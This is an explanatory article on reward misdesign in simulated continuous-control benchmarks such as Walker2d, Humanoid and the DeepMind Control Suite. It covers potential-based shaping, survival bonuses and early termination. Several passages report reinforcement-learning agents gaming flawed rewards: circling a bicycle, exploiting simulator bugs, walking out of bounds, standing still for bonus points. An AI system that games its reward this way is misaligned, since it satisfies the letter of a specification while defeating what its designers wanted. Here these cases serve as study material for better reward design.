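# Reward misdesign in continuous-control benchmarks: the DeepMind Control Suite and its relatives

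## What a continuous-control benchmark is and what its reward does

Continuous-control benchmarks are standard simulated tasks in which a program moves a body, such as a two-legged figure or a robot arm, by choosing the forces at its joints. Researchers use them to compare algorithms for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) tries actions, gets a number after each one, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total. "Continuous" refers mostly to the actions, because a motor can push with any strength between two limits, unlike a joystick with only a few positions.

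The reward is a number, and on these tasks a person has to write the formula for it, which is hard to do well. For example, an agent can collect a high total reward on a running task while the figure hops on one leg or slides on its back.

### A walker with six motors

Walker2d is a typical task. It runs in MuJoCo, a physics engine from 2012 that computes how jointed bodies move and what happens when they touch the ground. The figure has a torso, two thighs, two lower legs and two feet. It moves only in a vertical plane, so it can fall forwards or backwards but not sideways. The details below come from *Walker2D*, the documentation for the version that the non-profit Farama Foundation maintains in its Gymnasium library.

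At every step the agent receives 17 numbers. Eight describe the pose (the height and angle of the torso and the angles of six joints) and nine are velocities. The horizontal position is omitted by default, which encourages the agent to behave the same way wherever the figure is. The agent then outputs six numbers between −1 and 1, one torque for each hip, knee and ankle. The simulator applies those torques for four ticks of 0.002 seconds, so a step lasts 0.008 seconds and the agent makes 125 decisions per simulated second.

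An episode is one attempt at the task. It starts with the figure upright, in a slightly randomised pose, and lasts at most 1,000 steps, or eight seconds.

The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns its 17 numbers into six. Training adjusts the network, and the reward is the only source of information about walking used in training.

### Reward, return and discount

For Walker2d the reward at each step is:

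reward = 1 + forward speed in metres per second − 0.001 × (the sum of the six squared torques)

The 1 is a survival bonus, a constant reward for each step on which the figure has not fallen. The last term is a control cost, a penalty on large actions. With all six motors at full strength, the penalty is 0.006, which is tiny compared with the bonus. The episode terminates early if the torso drops below 0.8 metres, rises above 2 metres or tilts by more than one radian (about 57 degrees). An agent that falls therefore loses all the reward it could still have collected.

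The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. A figure that walks at a steady 1 metre per second for the whole episode gets a reward of slightly less than 2 per step, for a return just under 2,000.

Before summing the rewards, most algorithms multiply each one by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. If three steps bring rewards of 1, 2 and 2, the plain return is 5, but with γ = 0.9 the discounted return is 1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 2 = 4.42. As Barto explains in *Reinforcement Learning*, only the immediate reward counts at γ = 0, and the agent becomes more far-sighted as γ approaches 1. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to only 100, so training effectively accounts for rewards up to about 100 steps ahead, which is 0.8 seconds for the walker.

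Benchmark scores normally leave out the discount. In *DeepMind Control Suite*, Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018) explain that the notional objective of their tasks is the average reward over unlimited time, while their agents internally maximise a discounted sum and the published score is the undiscounted total over 1,000 steps. A policy that does well on one of these measures usually does well on the others.

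Forward speed is a dense reward because it varies at nearly every step, so the agent can use it to tell whether it is getting closer to the goal. A sparse reward is zero except at the goal. In the Control Suite's pendulum task, the agent gets 1 while the pole is within 30 degrees of vertical and 0 otherwise, and the motor has a sixth of the strength needed to lift the weight from the horizontal. The agent has to swing the pole back and forth several times before it gets any reward, and an untrained policy gets no feedback that favors doing so.

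Reward shaping means adding terms that guide learning but are not themselves the goal. Potential-based shaping, which adds the discounted change in a function of the state, provably leaves the best policies unchanged, but much of the shaping people add in practice has no such guarantee. The term is also used loosely. The essay *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) calls any reward "shaped" if it grows as the agent nears the goal, which is closer to what "dense" means here. On a task like Walker2d, it is unclear which terms are shaping, because the formula does not show whether staying upright is part of the goal or a hint about how to reach it.

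### What misdesign means

A reward function ranks all possible behaviours by their return. Reward misdesign means that this ranking differs from the one the designer intended.

The term "reward misdesign" follows Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They propose testing a reward function on two trajectories (records of what happened in an episode) when people agree which is better, to see whether the better one has the higher return. They compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking place. Of the nine published reward functions for which they had enough information to calculate both returns, seven gave the crash the higher return.

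The same check reveals a milder fault in Walker2d. A figure that hops on one leg at 1 metre per second earns almost the same return as one that strides at that speed, because the formula has no term for gait and the control cost can change the total by at most 6 points in 2,000. Most people who asked for a walker would prefer the stride.

Preference misalignment remains unsolved. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) still lists it among the recurring failures of reward design, along with reward hacking and redundancy (several reward terms that measure the same thing).

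### Three causes of odd behaviour

A trained figure sometimes moves strangely because the strange behaviour earns more reward than the intended one. Irpan relays a colleague's example, which he says is secondhand, of an agent learning to navigate a room. The episode ended if the agent walked out of bounds, with no penalty for doing so. Negative reward was plentiful inside the room and positive reward was hard to find, so the trained policy walked straight out and received zero. The learning worked as it should, and a better algorithm would have found the exit sooner. Such behaviour is usually called "reward hacking" or "specification gaming", but Knox and colleagues dislike both terms because they imply that the agent is at fault when it has correctly optimised a flawed formula.

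A local optimum is a behaviour that no small change improves, although a quite different behaviour would score higher. Irpan's clearest example is Reacher, a two-segment arm that should bring its tip to a target and gets more reward the closer it is. In one run, the network's random starting weights happened to produce near-maximal torques, and the arm spun. To escape, the agent needed to take several exploratory steps in a row that slowed the arm down, and in that run it never did. The reward was fine, because reaching the target earns more reward than spinning. Irpan thinks this kind of failure is much more common than reward hacking, though he bases this on experience and not on a count.

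Fixing one cause can also make the other worse. An obvious repair for the driving rewards is a much heavier penalty for crashing. Knox and colleagues consider the objection that an unskilled policy would then score higher by not driving, so training would settle on never moving. They propose keeping the true penalty in the task and phasing it in during training, so that the fix for the learning problem does not become a permanent flaw in the reward.

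The third possibility is that the simulator has an error. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) shows a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which a real robot could not do. Such errors are hard to avoid entirely. A simulator advances time in small steps, and every task must compromise between larger steps, which make the physics less stable, and smaller ones, which need more computation. The model of the body can also contain mistakes. In versions 2 to 4 of Walker2d, the left foot had a friction value of 1.9 and the right foot 0.9, which the Farama Foundation corrected in version 5. The mismatch may partly explain any uneven gait in older results.

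Distinguishing simulator exploits from reward misdesign is useful when repairing a benchmark, because correcting the physics can remove the slide without changing the reward. A simulator exploit could still be called misdesign, since the reward function did reward the slide. Krakovna and colleagues treat both as a misspecified task because the designer made a false assumption in either case.

To test whether the reward is to blame for an undesirable behaviour, Knox and colleagues suggest estimating the return of the recorded trajectory and of the same trajectory changed just enough to remove the undesirable part. If the worse behaviour has the higher return, the reward is at fault. This is difficult with walking figures because the edited trajectory has to obey the physics, so in practice someone needs a second policy that walks properly. Often nobody trains one, and the diagnosis remains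 a guess. *Training in Task Space to Speed Up and Guide Reinforcement Learning*, for instance, describes the flailing arms of one well-known simulated humanoid as a "probable local optimum".

### Why games have it easier

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012), an earlier popular benchmark for reinforcement learning, mostly avoided reward misdesign. It gave researchers access to games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The reward is typically the change in the game's score from one frame to the next. Game companies had designed the scores for human players, and Bellemare and colleagues considered this a main attraction because it keeps out the experimenter's bias. *CALE* (2024), a version of the platform with continuous actions, makes the same argument.

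People can also play the games, which gives a rough way to interpret a learning method's score. Bellemare and colleagues had a beginner try some of them, and in the submarine game Seaquest the beginner averaged 156 points, against 665 for the best of their learning methods.

A game's built-in score does not guarantee a well-designed reward. In Tennis, Double Dunk and Journey Escape, the best policy in the same learning experiments was to do nothing, which avoids losing points. In Tennis, an agent could keep the game going forever by never serving, so the platform needed a time limit. These games are exceptions in a large collection.

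*Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (Heess, TB and colleagues, 2017) points out that games come with a well-defined reward, whereas for locomotion the right reward is unclear and a naive choice can give surprising results. Different groups have written different rewards for much the same planar walker. Heess and colleagues rewarded forward speed and penalised both large torques and a torso outside set limits of height and angle. Walker2d gives a fixed bonus for staying up. The Control Suite uses its tolerance function to combine uprightness, torso height and speed into a number between 0 and 1, and never ends an episode because of a fall. All three are reasonable attempts at "walk", but a policy that is best under one need not be best under another. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) formalises the general problem that the designer's true reward is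 too complex to write down exactly, so the agent optimises a proxy for it.

Simulation makes rewards easier to write but doesn't ensure that they are right. As Irpan notes, a simulator provides the exact position of everything, so a reward based on distance or speed takes a line or two of code. On a real robot, the same reward would need sensors.

Testers put more than ten man-years into the Atari games, partly to catch tasks that players could solve by "cheats", according to Tassa and colleagues, who got the figure from Bellemare. A person cannot test Walker2d that way, because it would mean setting six torques 125 times a second. The 2018 Control Suite paper states without qualification that humans cannot solve continuous control tasks. *dm_control* (Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues, 2020), which describes the wider software package, limits the claim to many such tasks and to "standard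 input devices". This seems fairer, since a better input device might help with the simple ones.

Instead, they ran several learning algorithms on every task and revised it until they were satisfied that the physics was not exploitable and that at least one agent solved the task correctly. This is sensible, but it can only reveal the loopholes that those algorithms find. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may reach an intricate unintended solution that a weaker one misses. A reward that seemed sound in 2018 could therefore fail later with a stronger algorithm, even if nobody had changed it.

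### The main benchmarks

Two collections of continuous-control tasks appeared in 2016. OpenAI Gym included a set of MuJoCo tasks, such as Walker2d, which Tassa and colleagues were calling the de facto benchmark by 2018. *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2016) came with rllab, a package of tasks and reference algorithms meant to make results reproducible. The DeepMind Control Suite followed in January 2018, with equivalents of nearly all the Gym bodies and many others. SURREAL (2018), Meta-World (2019) and RLBench (2019) shifted the focus to robot manipulation and agents that learn many tasks.

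Gymnasium continues the Gym tasks, with the walker now at version 5, and lets users change the weights in the reward. The Control Suite's designers instead ask people not to modify the tasks, so that scores stay comparable.

Both are mainly used to compare algorithms. Researchers run each algorithm on the same tasks, plot return against training time, and see which curve rises faster or ends higher. A loophole may not matter much for this purpose. Krakovna and colleagues argue that finding one is a good sign if the question is whether an algorithm can maximise a given objective. But Knox and colleagues warn that even in these comparisons, when designers tune a reward by watching a particular algorithm learn, later results tend to favour that algorithm. The Control Suite's designers revised their tasks using a variety of agents, which should weaken the effect, but algorithms that work very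 differently from those agents may still start at a disadvantage.

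## Early exploits and the theory of reward shaping, 1994 to 1999

Simulated bodies moved in unplanned ways long before reinforcement learning had standard benchmarks. In 1994 Karl Sims, who worked in computer graphics at Thinking Machines Corporation, used a genetic algorithm to evolve simulated creatures made of rectangular blocks. The algorithm started with random designs for both the body and its controller, simulated each creature for perhaps ten seconds, and gave it a single fitness score. Typically the best fifth of 300 creatures survived each generation, and mutated or recombined copies of them replaced the rest.

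The fitness score served the same purpose as a return, and it was just as hard to design. For walking, Sims measured horizontal speed, but a creature can move fast by falling over. So he let each creature collapse before the test, with friction and muscle forces switched off, until its centre of mass stopped sinking. For swimming, he measured the greatest distance from the starting point so that swimming in circles would not score well. He also gave extra weight to speed late in the trial, because otherwise one big push at the start might have been enough for a high score.

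Some of Sims's "walkers" hopped, some crawled like inchworms, and some wagged a limb in the air to rock themselves forward. Sims used "walking" loosely for any movement on land and welcomed the variety, so this wasn't misdesign, though the same score would have disappointed someone who wanted a natural gait.

Other creatures exploited the physics. Some grew paddles and moved by hitting themselves with them, which worked because of a bug in how the simulator handled conservation of momentum. Sims warned that any bug that leaks energy, and even round-off errors, "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures", a remark the Control Suite's designers cited in 2018. He called letting creatures find the bugs a lazy and often amusing way to debug a simulator, though not the most practical one. His web page on the project, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, also points to a video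 of "bloopers" in which creatures found unexpected ways to cheat.

"Inevitably" is too strong, because a search that tries a few tens of thousands of designs can miss a bug. Still, it is sensible to assume when building a simulator that every bug will be found. More accurate physics would have stopped the paddles but not the falling, since falling over really does produce speed.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

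*Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes the best-known early case of a misdesigned reward in reinforcement learning. The agent had to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal.

Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), describes an agent that learned to balance a bicycle when its only feedback was a penalty for falling. It observed the bicycle's lean angle, the speed and acceleration of the lean, and the angle and turning speed of the handlebars. At each step it chose a torque for the handlebars and could also shift its weight sideways. In one run, the longest of the first 151 rides was 7 metres. On average, agents needed about 500 falls before they could stay up for 1,000 seconds, at which point training stopped.

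A penalty for falling was enough on its own to teach the agent to balance, because a beginner on a bicycle falls constantly and every fall gives it feedback. But the goal was 1,000 metres away, and an agent that had only just learned to balance would almost never reach it by accident. Randløv and Alstrøm therefore used shaping, which reinforcement learning borrowed from behavioural psychology, where a trainer rewards an animal for steps towards the desired behaviour.

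Their first attempt rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. On every lap it earned reward for about half the time, while heading towards the goal, and lost none while heading away, so the reward function encouraged the circling, as they noted.

Circling was not necessarily the best possible policy under that reward, although people often retell the story as if it were. A bicycle that heads straight for the goal collects the bonus the whole way, at least twice as fast as one that circles. The advantage of circling is that it never has to end, but discounting makes distant rewards worth little. With enough discounting, circling would be only a local optimum, but the bonus would still be at fault because it rewarded circling.

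Randløv and Alstrøm's diagnosis implies that the penalty for riding a metre away should equal the reward for riding a metre closer, so that riding in a closed circle earns nothing. They eventually got the bicycle to the goal, using one network for balance and another for steering. About twenty years later, Le and Chung showed that a single agent with a newer algorithm could balance and steer to a target without shaping, so part of the original difficulty came from the algorithms of the time.

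### A bonus that cannot change the best policy

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell formalized the repair in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, as a theorem about which bonuses a designer can add to a reward without changing which policies are optimal.

Their answer uses a potential function, written Φ, which assigns a number to every state. When action a takes the agent from state s to state s′, the shaping reward is

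F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the same discount factor that the agent uses for its other rewards. The agent then learns from the original reward plus F. The designer can choose any Φ, for example minus the distance to the goal.

With γ = 1, potential-based shaping works like paying a hiker for every metre climbed and charging the same amount for every metre descended. The hiker earns nothing overall from any walk that ends where it began, whatever the route.

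The proof is short. Call the states that the agent visits s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. After discounting, the first three shaping rewards contribute

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)]

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). They cancel, which leaves γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). The same thing happens however many steps there are, so after n steps the total is

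γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as n grows, leaving −Φ(s₀). This term depends only on the starting state, which the policy doesn't affect, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount. A policy that was 4 points better than another before shaping is still 4 points better afterwards.

Klassen (2016), in lecture slides that share the paper's title, presents a version of the proof based on single decisions. A Q-value is the return an agent can expect if it takes a given action in a given state and then follows some policy. Shaping lowers the Q-value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action remains the best. The reduction is the same whichever policy the agent follows, so shaping also preserves near-optimal policies, which matters because trained agents are rarely exactly optimal.

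Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, apart from rescaling the whole reward, any bonus without this form may change the best policy. Such a bonus can be harmless in a particular environment, but nobody can guarantee that without knowing how the environment works. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extended the result by characterising the full set of transformations that preserve optimal policies.

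### A loop of three states

A made-up example shows the difference. Three places, A, B and C, are 3, 2 and 1 metres from a goal. The agent can go from A to B and from B to C. At C it can either enter the goal, which gives a reward of 5 and ends the episode, or go back to A.

A progress bonus gives a reward of 1 for each metre gained and nothing for a metre lost. An agent that gains one metre from A to B and another from B to C, then returns to A, receives 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 per lap and can repeat the lap indefinitely.

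In the potential-based version, Φ is minus the distance to the goal, so it is −3 at A, −2 at B, −1 at C and 0 at the goal. Without discounting, the same lap earns 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

Discounting makes the individual rewards look odd, but the theorem still holds. With γ = 0.9, going from A to B pays 0.9 × (−2) + 3 = 1.2, going from B to C pays 1.1, and going back from C to A costs 1.7. These add up to 0.6, so a lap seems to pay after all. But the agent discounts later rewards, and over unlimited laps the discounted total comes to exactly 3, or −Φ(A). An agent that goes straight to the goal also gets exactly 3 from the shaping. The full discounted returns from A are:

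| Policy | Goal reward only | With plain progress bonus | With potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the goal | 4.05 | 6.76 | 7.05 |
| Circle forever | 0 | 7.01 | 3.00 |

The plain bonus makes circling the better policy. With potential-based shaping, reaching the goal beats circling by 4.05, the same margin as with no shaping. In this example, a goal reward above about 5.3 would also have made reaching the goal the better policy under the plain bonus, so a bad shaping term can go unnoticed until someone changes another number in the reward.

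Without discounting, no finite goal reward would outweigh a loop with positive net reward that the agent can repeat indefinitely. Klassen gives the example of a bicycle on a line where every move has a reward of −1, a move towards the goal earns a bonus of 3, and reaching the goal earns 100. Rolling forward one place and back again gives a net reward of 1, so enough repetitions earn more than the 100 for reaching the goal.

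### What must hold when an episode ends

The leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) vanishes if the episode never ends. If the episode ends after a few steps, the total shaping reward includes the potential of the final state, so policies that end in different places or at different times get different amounts. The usual solution is to set the potential of every terminal state to zero, as Grzes (2017) worked out in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*.

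This is easy to get wrong. Suppose someone adds 10 to all the potentials in the loop to keep them positive, so that A has a potential of 7. Suppose also that the agent can end the episode at A by falling over, and that the fallen state has the same potential because it is in the same place. Falling gives a shaping total of 0.9 × 7 − 7 = −0.7, while circling forever gives −7. Both were worth 0 under the original reward, so an agent that hasn't yet found the goal now has a reason to fall over. Giving the fallen state a potential of 0 removes this preference, because falling then gives −7 as well.

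This matters more when the episode ends early. With γ = 0.99, the return of a walker that falls after 50 steps includes about 61% of the final potential. If the episode runs to a time limit of 1,000 steps, the share is about 0.004%.

Adding a constant reward at every step can also change which policy is best if a fall can end the episode. In a task that never ends, a bonus of 1 per step is potential-based, because with γ = 0.99 it corresponds to a potential of −100 in every state. It raises every policy's return by 100, so their ranking stays the same. If a fall ends the episode, the fallen state would need a potential of 0, and the constant bonus is no longer potential-based.

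For tasks without discounting, the theorem needs an additional assumption. Klassen states it as the requirement that every policy is certain to eventually reach a final state, which the agent can't leave and where it earns no more reward. A task that lets the agent circle forever breaks this condition.

### What the theorem does not promise

The theorem covers which policies are optimal but not how quickly an agent will find one. It holds for any potential function Φ, including one that leads the agent away from the goal for most of training.

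Several algorithms start with a table of guesses for the Q-values and correct them with experience. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) proved that, for these algorithms, an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates throughout learning as an agent without shaping that has Φ added to its initial guesses. Shaping therefore saves time when Φ improves those guesses, but a poor Φ adds errors that the agent has to unlearn.

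The ideal choice of Φ is the optimal value function, which gives the best return available from each state. An agent would then only need to look one step ahead, because the shaping already accounts for everything later. A designer who knew this function would have little need to train an agent, so Ng, Harada and Russell suggested approximating it. One of their tests used a square grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and a move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time, and otherwise in a random one. They estimated the value of a square as minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8, so a square 8 steps away gets −10. They also tried half of that estimate, and a harder grid where the agent had to collect flags in order. They reported substantial reductions in learning time.

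The theorem also does not correct a bad base reward. Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of policies, including any mistakes in it. Walker2d, for example, gives nearly the same return for hopping and striding at the same speed, and no potential-based term can widen that gap. A designer who wants striding has to change the reward itself, using a term that does alter how policies rank.

### A test on a humanoid robot

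Most early tests of potential-based shaping used grid worlds or simple balancing problems, and shaping generally sped up learning. In 2018, Malysheva, Kudenko and Shpilman tried it on a two-legged body confined to a plane, using reference motions as the potential. Learning was again faster, but the gain depended heavily on the quality of those motions.

Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, ran a more demanding comparison. They trained a simulated MIT Humanoid to run in three dimensions while following commands for speed and turning rate. They held the arms still, so the policy controlled ten leg joints. The baseline reward function rewarded following the commands and penalized jerky or forceful actions, approaching the limits of the joints and motors, and ending the episode, for example by tipping over.

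Jeon and colleagues added three shaping terms to this baseline reward, for an upright torso, a body height of 0.6 metres, and leg joints that were symmetrical and did not twist. One version added these terms directly to the reward at every step, as most robotics work does. Another used the same terms as potentials and rewarded only changes in them. A third used the baseline reward alone. Each version had ten training runs of 4,096 simulated robots. They compared the results on the baseline reward only, so that a policy could not gain points from the shaping terms.

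All three versions reached similar performance within 1,000 training iterations. The potential-based version learned slightly faster and ended slightly higher, but the paper calls the improvement marginal. Its results were also more consistent, with a variance between runs of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct shaping and 2.025 for the baseline.

Varying the weight of one shaping term at a time, from a tenth of its tuned value to ten times that value, gave a clearer result. Direct shaping was much more sensitive to these changes than potential-based shaping. At high weights, the policy maximised the shaping term even when that made it run worse. The reward for an upright torso did the most harm, because a running body naturally leans and sways. Potential-based shaping gave acceptable policies over a far wider range of weights, which is a practical advantage because tuning weights takes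 up much of the time in this kind of work.

Even at the tuned weights, direct shaping influenced the final policy more than potential-based shaping did. Robots trained with a direct reward for a height of 0.6 metres ran at an average height of 0.596 metres. Those trained with the same term as a potential averaged 0.639 metres, which suggests that the term had guided learning without fixing the final posture.

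The experiment is not a strict test of the theorem, because Jeon and colleagues set γ to 1 in the shaping term while the learning algorithm used 0.99. They found that using 0.99 in both made training unstable. When the discounts match, the shaping term can reward or penalize an agent for standing still. In the three-state example, an agent that stays at A would collect 0.3 at every step, and with positive potentials it would be penalized instead. Over a long enough future, these amounts do not change which policy is best, but they can mislead an agent while it is still learning.

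Φ(s′) − Φ(s) equals the correct term, 0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s), plus 0.01Φ(s′), so the robots received proper potential-based shaping plus a direct reward of one hundredth of the potential. For the upright-torso term at ten times its tuned weight, this extra reward is at most 0.1 per step, while following the speed command gives up to 10. The direct version of the term started from a higher tuned weight and reached 50 per step at the top of its range, so it isn't surprising that it overwhelmed the running and the potential-based version did not.

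Robots trained on the baseline reward alone tended to run with their legs turned inward and often ended the episode during fast turns. Jeon and colleagues think the inward stance helped with sideways balance early in training, when avoiding termination mattered most, and then persisted. Both kinds of shaping removed it. Proper potential-based shaping cannot change which gait is best, and the leftover direct reward was tiny, so the inward stance was probably a local optimum that shaping helped training avoid.

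## The survival bonus and early termination in OpenAI Gym, from 2016

Most of the 2016 Gym locomotion tasks combine a survival bonus with early termination, so their agents have much the same early incentive to stay up as Jeon's robots.

Some earlier work penalized falling instead of rewarding survival. In *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015), the simulated walkers received a reward for moving forward, a small penalty for their actions, and a penalty for hard impacts, which was meant to encourage smooth gaits over hopping. A fall brought a negative reward and ended the episode.

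A bonus for staying up and a penalty for falling are nearly the same thing. An agent that collects a bonus b at every step and falls at step n gets a discounted total of

b(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) = b/(1 − γ) − γⁿ × b/(1 − γ)

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is a penalty of b/(1 − γ), which the agent receives when it falls. With γ = 0.99 and no time limit, a bonus of 1 per step therefore ranks policies exactly as a penalty of 100 for falling would. The published scores look very different, however, because the bonus can add thousands of points unrelated to speed.

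### The rewards of 2016

*Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* gives the reward formulas for the robots in rllab. In this table, v is the forward speed and A is the sum of the squared actions.

| Robot | Reward per step | The episode ends early if |
|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah (two legs, moves in a plane) | v − 0.05A | (no rule) |
| Hopper (one leg, moves in a plane) | v − 0.005A + 1 | the body drops below 0.7 m or tilts by more than 0.2 radians |
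| Walker (two legs, moves in a plane) | v − 0.005A | the body leaves the range 0.8 to 2 m or tilts by more than 1 radian |
| Ant (four legs) | v − 0.005A − contact cost + 0.05 | the body leaves the range 0.2 to 1 m |
| Humanoid | v − 0.0005A − contact cost − deviation cost + 0.2 | the body leaves the range 0.8 to 2 m |

The contact cost penalises forces between the body and the ground. The deviation cost is 0.005 times the sum of the squared sideways and vertical speeds, and it discourages the humanoid from veering or bouncing. Episodes lasted at most 500 steps, and the agents learned with γ = 0.99.

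The paper prints the Hopper's tilt rule backwards, so that the episode would end whenever the body was nearly upright. This must be a slip. *2020 01 12 Mujoco* (2020), a blog post, reproduces Gym's code for the same robot, in which the tilt must stay within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) either way.

Gym uses the same components as rllab in different amounts. Its Walker2d has a bonus of 1 per step, whereas rllab's walker has none. Its Humanoid has a bonus of 5, 25 times rllab's. Gym's HalfCheetah, like rllab's, has neither a bonus nor a fall rule, so its score depends only on speed and effort.

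Scores from the two packages are therefore not comparable, even for robots with the same name. Mania, Guy and Recht left the humanoid out of one comparison of algorithms in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) because the competing results came from the rllab version.

### Standing still for 5,000 points

Gym's Humanoid has a torso, two legs, two arms and 17 motors. The Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* documentation gives its reward at each step as

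reward = 5 + 1.25 × forward speed − 0.1 × (the sum of the 17 squared torques) − contact cost

The episode ends after 1,000 steps, or earlier if the height of the torso's centre leaves the range from 1 to 2 metres. Each step lasts 0.015 seconds, so a full episode lasts 15 seconds. Torques are limited to 0.4 in either direction, so the penalty for maximum effort is only 0.27 per step. The contact penalty multiplies the squared forces by half a millionth.

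At these rates, one second upright earns 333 points, as much as moving forward 4 metres at 83 points per metre. A humanoid that stands still for the whole episode earns 5,000 points, minus a small penalty for the effort of balancing. Mania and colleagues point out that it earns slightly more than 5,000 if it falls forward at the end.

This matters because researchers often compared algorithms by counting the episodes each one needed to reach a set score. For Humanoid, one group had used a threshold of 2,500 and another 5,280. A figure can reach 2,500 by standing for seven and a half seconds and then collapsing. One that stays up for the full 15 seconds can reach 5,280 by travelling 3.4 to 6.6 metres, depending on how much effort it uses, if contact costs are negligible. Mania and colleagues did not believe these thresholds were meaningful for locomotion, and they used 6,000, as an earlier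 study had.

The higher threshold is better, since a humanoid that stays up for the whole episode must cover at least 12 metres to reach it, which is a slow walk. But a humanoid that runs fast and then falls can also reach 6,000. The best policies that Mania and colleagues found averaged over 11,500 points, or 11.5 per step, and a humanoid running at that rate would pass 6,000 in under eight seconds.

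### Training without the bonus

Mania and colleagues also found that the bonus hindered learning. Their method, Augmented Random Search, is much simpler than most. The policy is a table of numbers that the program multiplies by the observations to get the torques. The method runs one episode with a set of random changes added to the table and another with the same changes subtracted from it. After trying many pairs, it moves the table towards the changes that brought higher returns.

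With the bonus in place, this search produced robots that stood still for a thousand steps. Suppose one change to the table makes the humanoid lunge a metre forward and fall after one second. It earns roughly 416 points, 333 from the bonus and 83 for the metre, while a policy that stands still earns 5,000. The search therefore moves away from the lunge, although lunging is closer to walking than standing is. Without the bonus, the lunge would score higher than standing still, by 83 points to zero.

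They therefore subtracted the bonus during training and restored it for the final evaluation. They suggest that the designers included it to help policies that choose actions partly at random. The randomness keeps the body moving, so such a policy is less likely to settle into standing still. Their own policies were deterministic.

When a fall ends the episode, subtracting the bonus can change which policy scores higher. Suppose one humanoid sprints at 5 metres per second for five seconds and falls, while another walks at 1.5 metres per second for the full 15. Ignoring the costs, the sprinter scores higher without the bonus, by 2,083 points to 1,875, but the walker scores higher with it, by 6,875 to 3,750. The search could therefore have settled on fast policies that fell over and did badly in the evaluation. On Humanoid this mostly did not happen, and the scores above 11,500 were the highest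 anyone had reported. Some slower runs, though, ended in odd gaits such as hopping on one leg.

### Bonuses of 0, 1 and 5

*Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020) varied the size of the survival bonus for the two-legged walker in PyBullet, a free physics simulator with its own versions of the Gym tasks. The walker's reward combines the bonus, which is 1 by default, with a term for forward speed and penalties for effort, unnecessary collisions and pushing joints to their limits.

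Reda and colleagues used the learning algorithm TD3, which trains networks to estimate the return from each action and adjusts a policy network towards actions with high estimates. They trained policies with survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5, repeating each experiment ten times with different random seeds. They tested all the policies without a bonus, because otherwise those trained with a bonus of 5 would have had a large advantage.

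The default bonus of 1 worked far better than no bonus or a bonus of 5. With no bonus, the walker fell forward and training rarely reached a basic gait. With a bonus of 5, it balanced and never took a step. "Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control", the paper that introduced rllab, had already described both behaviours as apparent local optima early in training, when a robot cannot yet move far without falling.

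A made-up example shows how the bonus can have this effect. Suppose a walker can dive, which moves it at 0.5 metres per second for 50 steps before it hits the ground. It can also stand still forever, or walk forever at 1 metre per second. Ignoring the penalties, the discounted returns with γ = 0.99 are:

| Bonus per step | Dive | Stand | Walk | Chance of success above which trying to walk beats standing |
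|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 100 | Any |
| 1 | 59 | 100 | 200 | 29% |
| 5 | 217 | 500 | 600 | 74% |

The last column assumes that a failed attempt to walk ends in a dive. With a bonus below about 0.33, diving earns more reward than standing, so an agent early in training has little incentive to learn balance. With a bonus of 5, standing earns so much that attempting a step is worthwhile only if the agent will probably succeed, and it probably won't early in training.

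Walking has the highest return in every row, so falling forward and standing still are failures of learning, at least in this example. A designer who checked only whether good behaviour outscored bad behaviour would find nothing wrong with any of the three bonuses.

Reda and colleagues tested three values of the survival bonus on one robot with one algorithm, and they warn that other algorithms may respond differently. Their experiment doesn't show how wide the workable range around 1 is. The effect of a bonus also depends on the other reward terms, so a bonus of 5 in PyBullet's walker may not have the same effect as a bonus of 5 in Gym's Humanoid.

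Both studies found that a large bonus can lead an agent to stand still. Their results seem to conflict on training without a bonus, which worked for random search but failed for TD3. One likely reason is that the two methods explore differently. Random search tries a changed policy for a whole episode, so a single change can produce a sustained new movement. TD3, as Reda and colleagues ran it, added independent noise to each action, which seldom produces a whole stride.

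The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks, because Walker2d may need some bonus. When Mania and colleagues repeated their training with 100 random seeds, it succeeded about 70% of the time on the other Gym robots but only 20% on Walker2d. However, they did not run the same test with the bonus left in.

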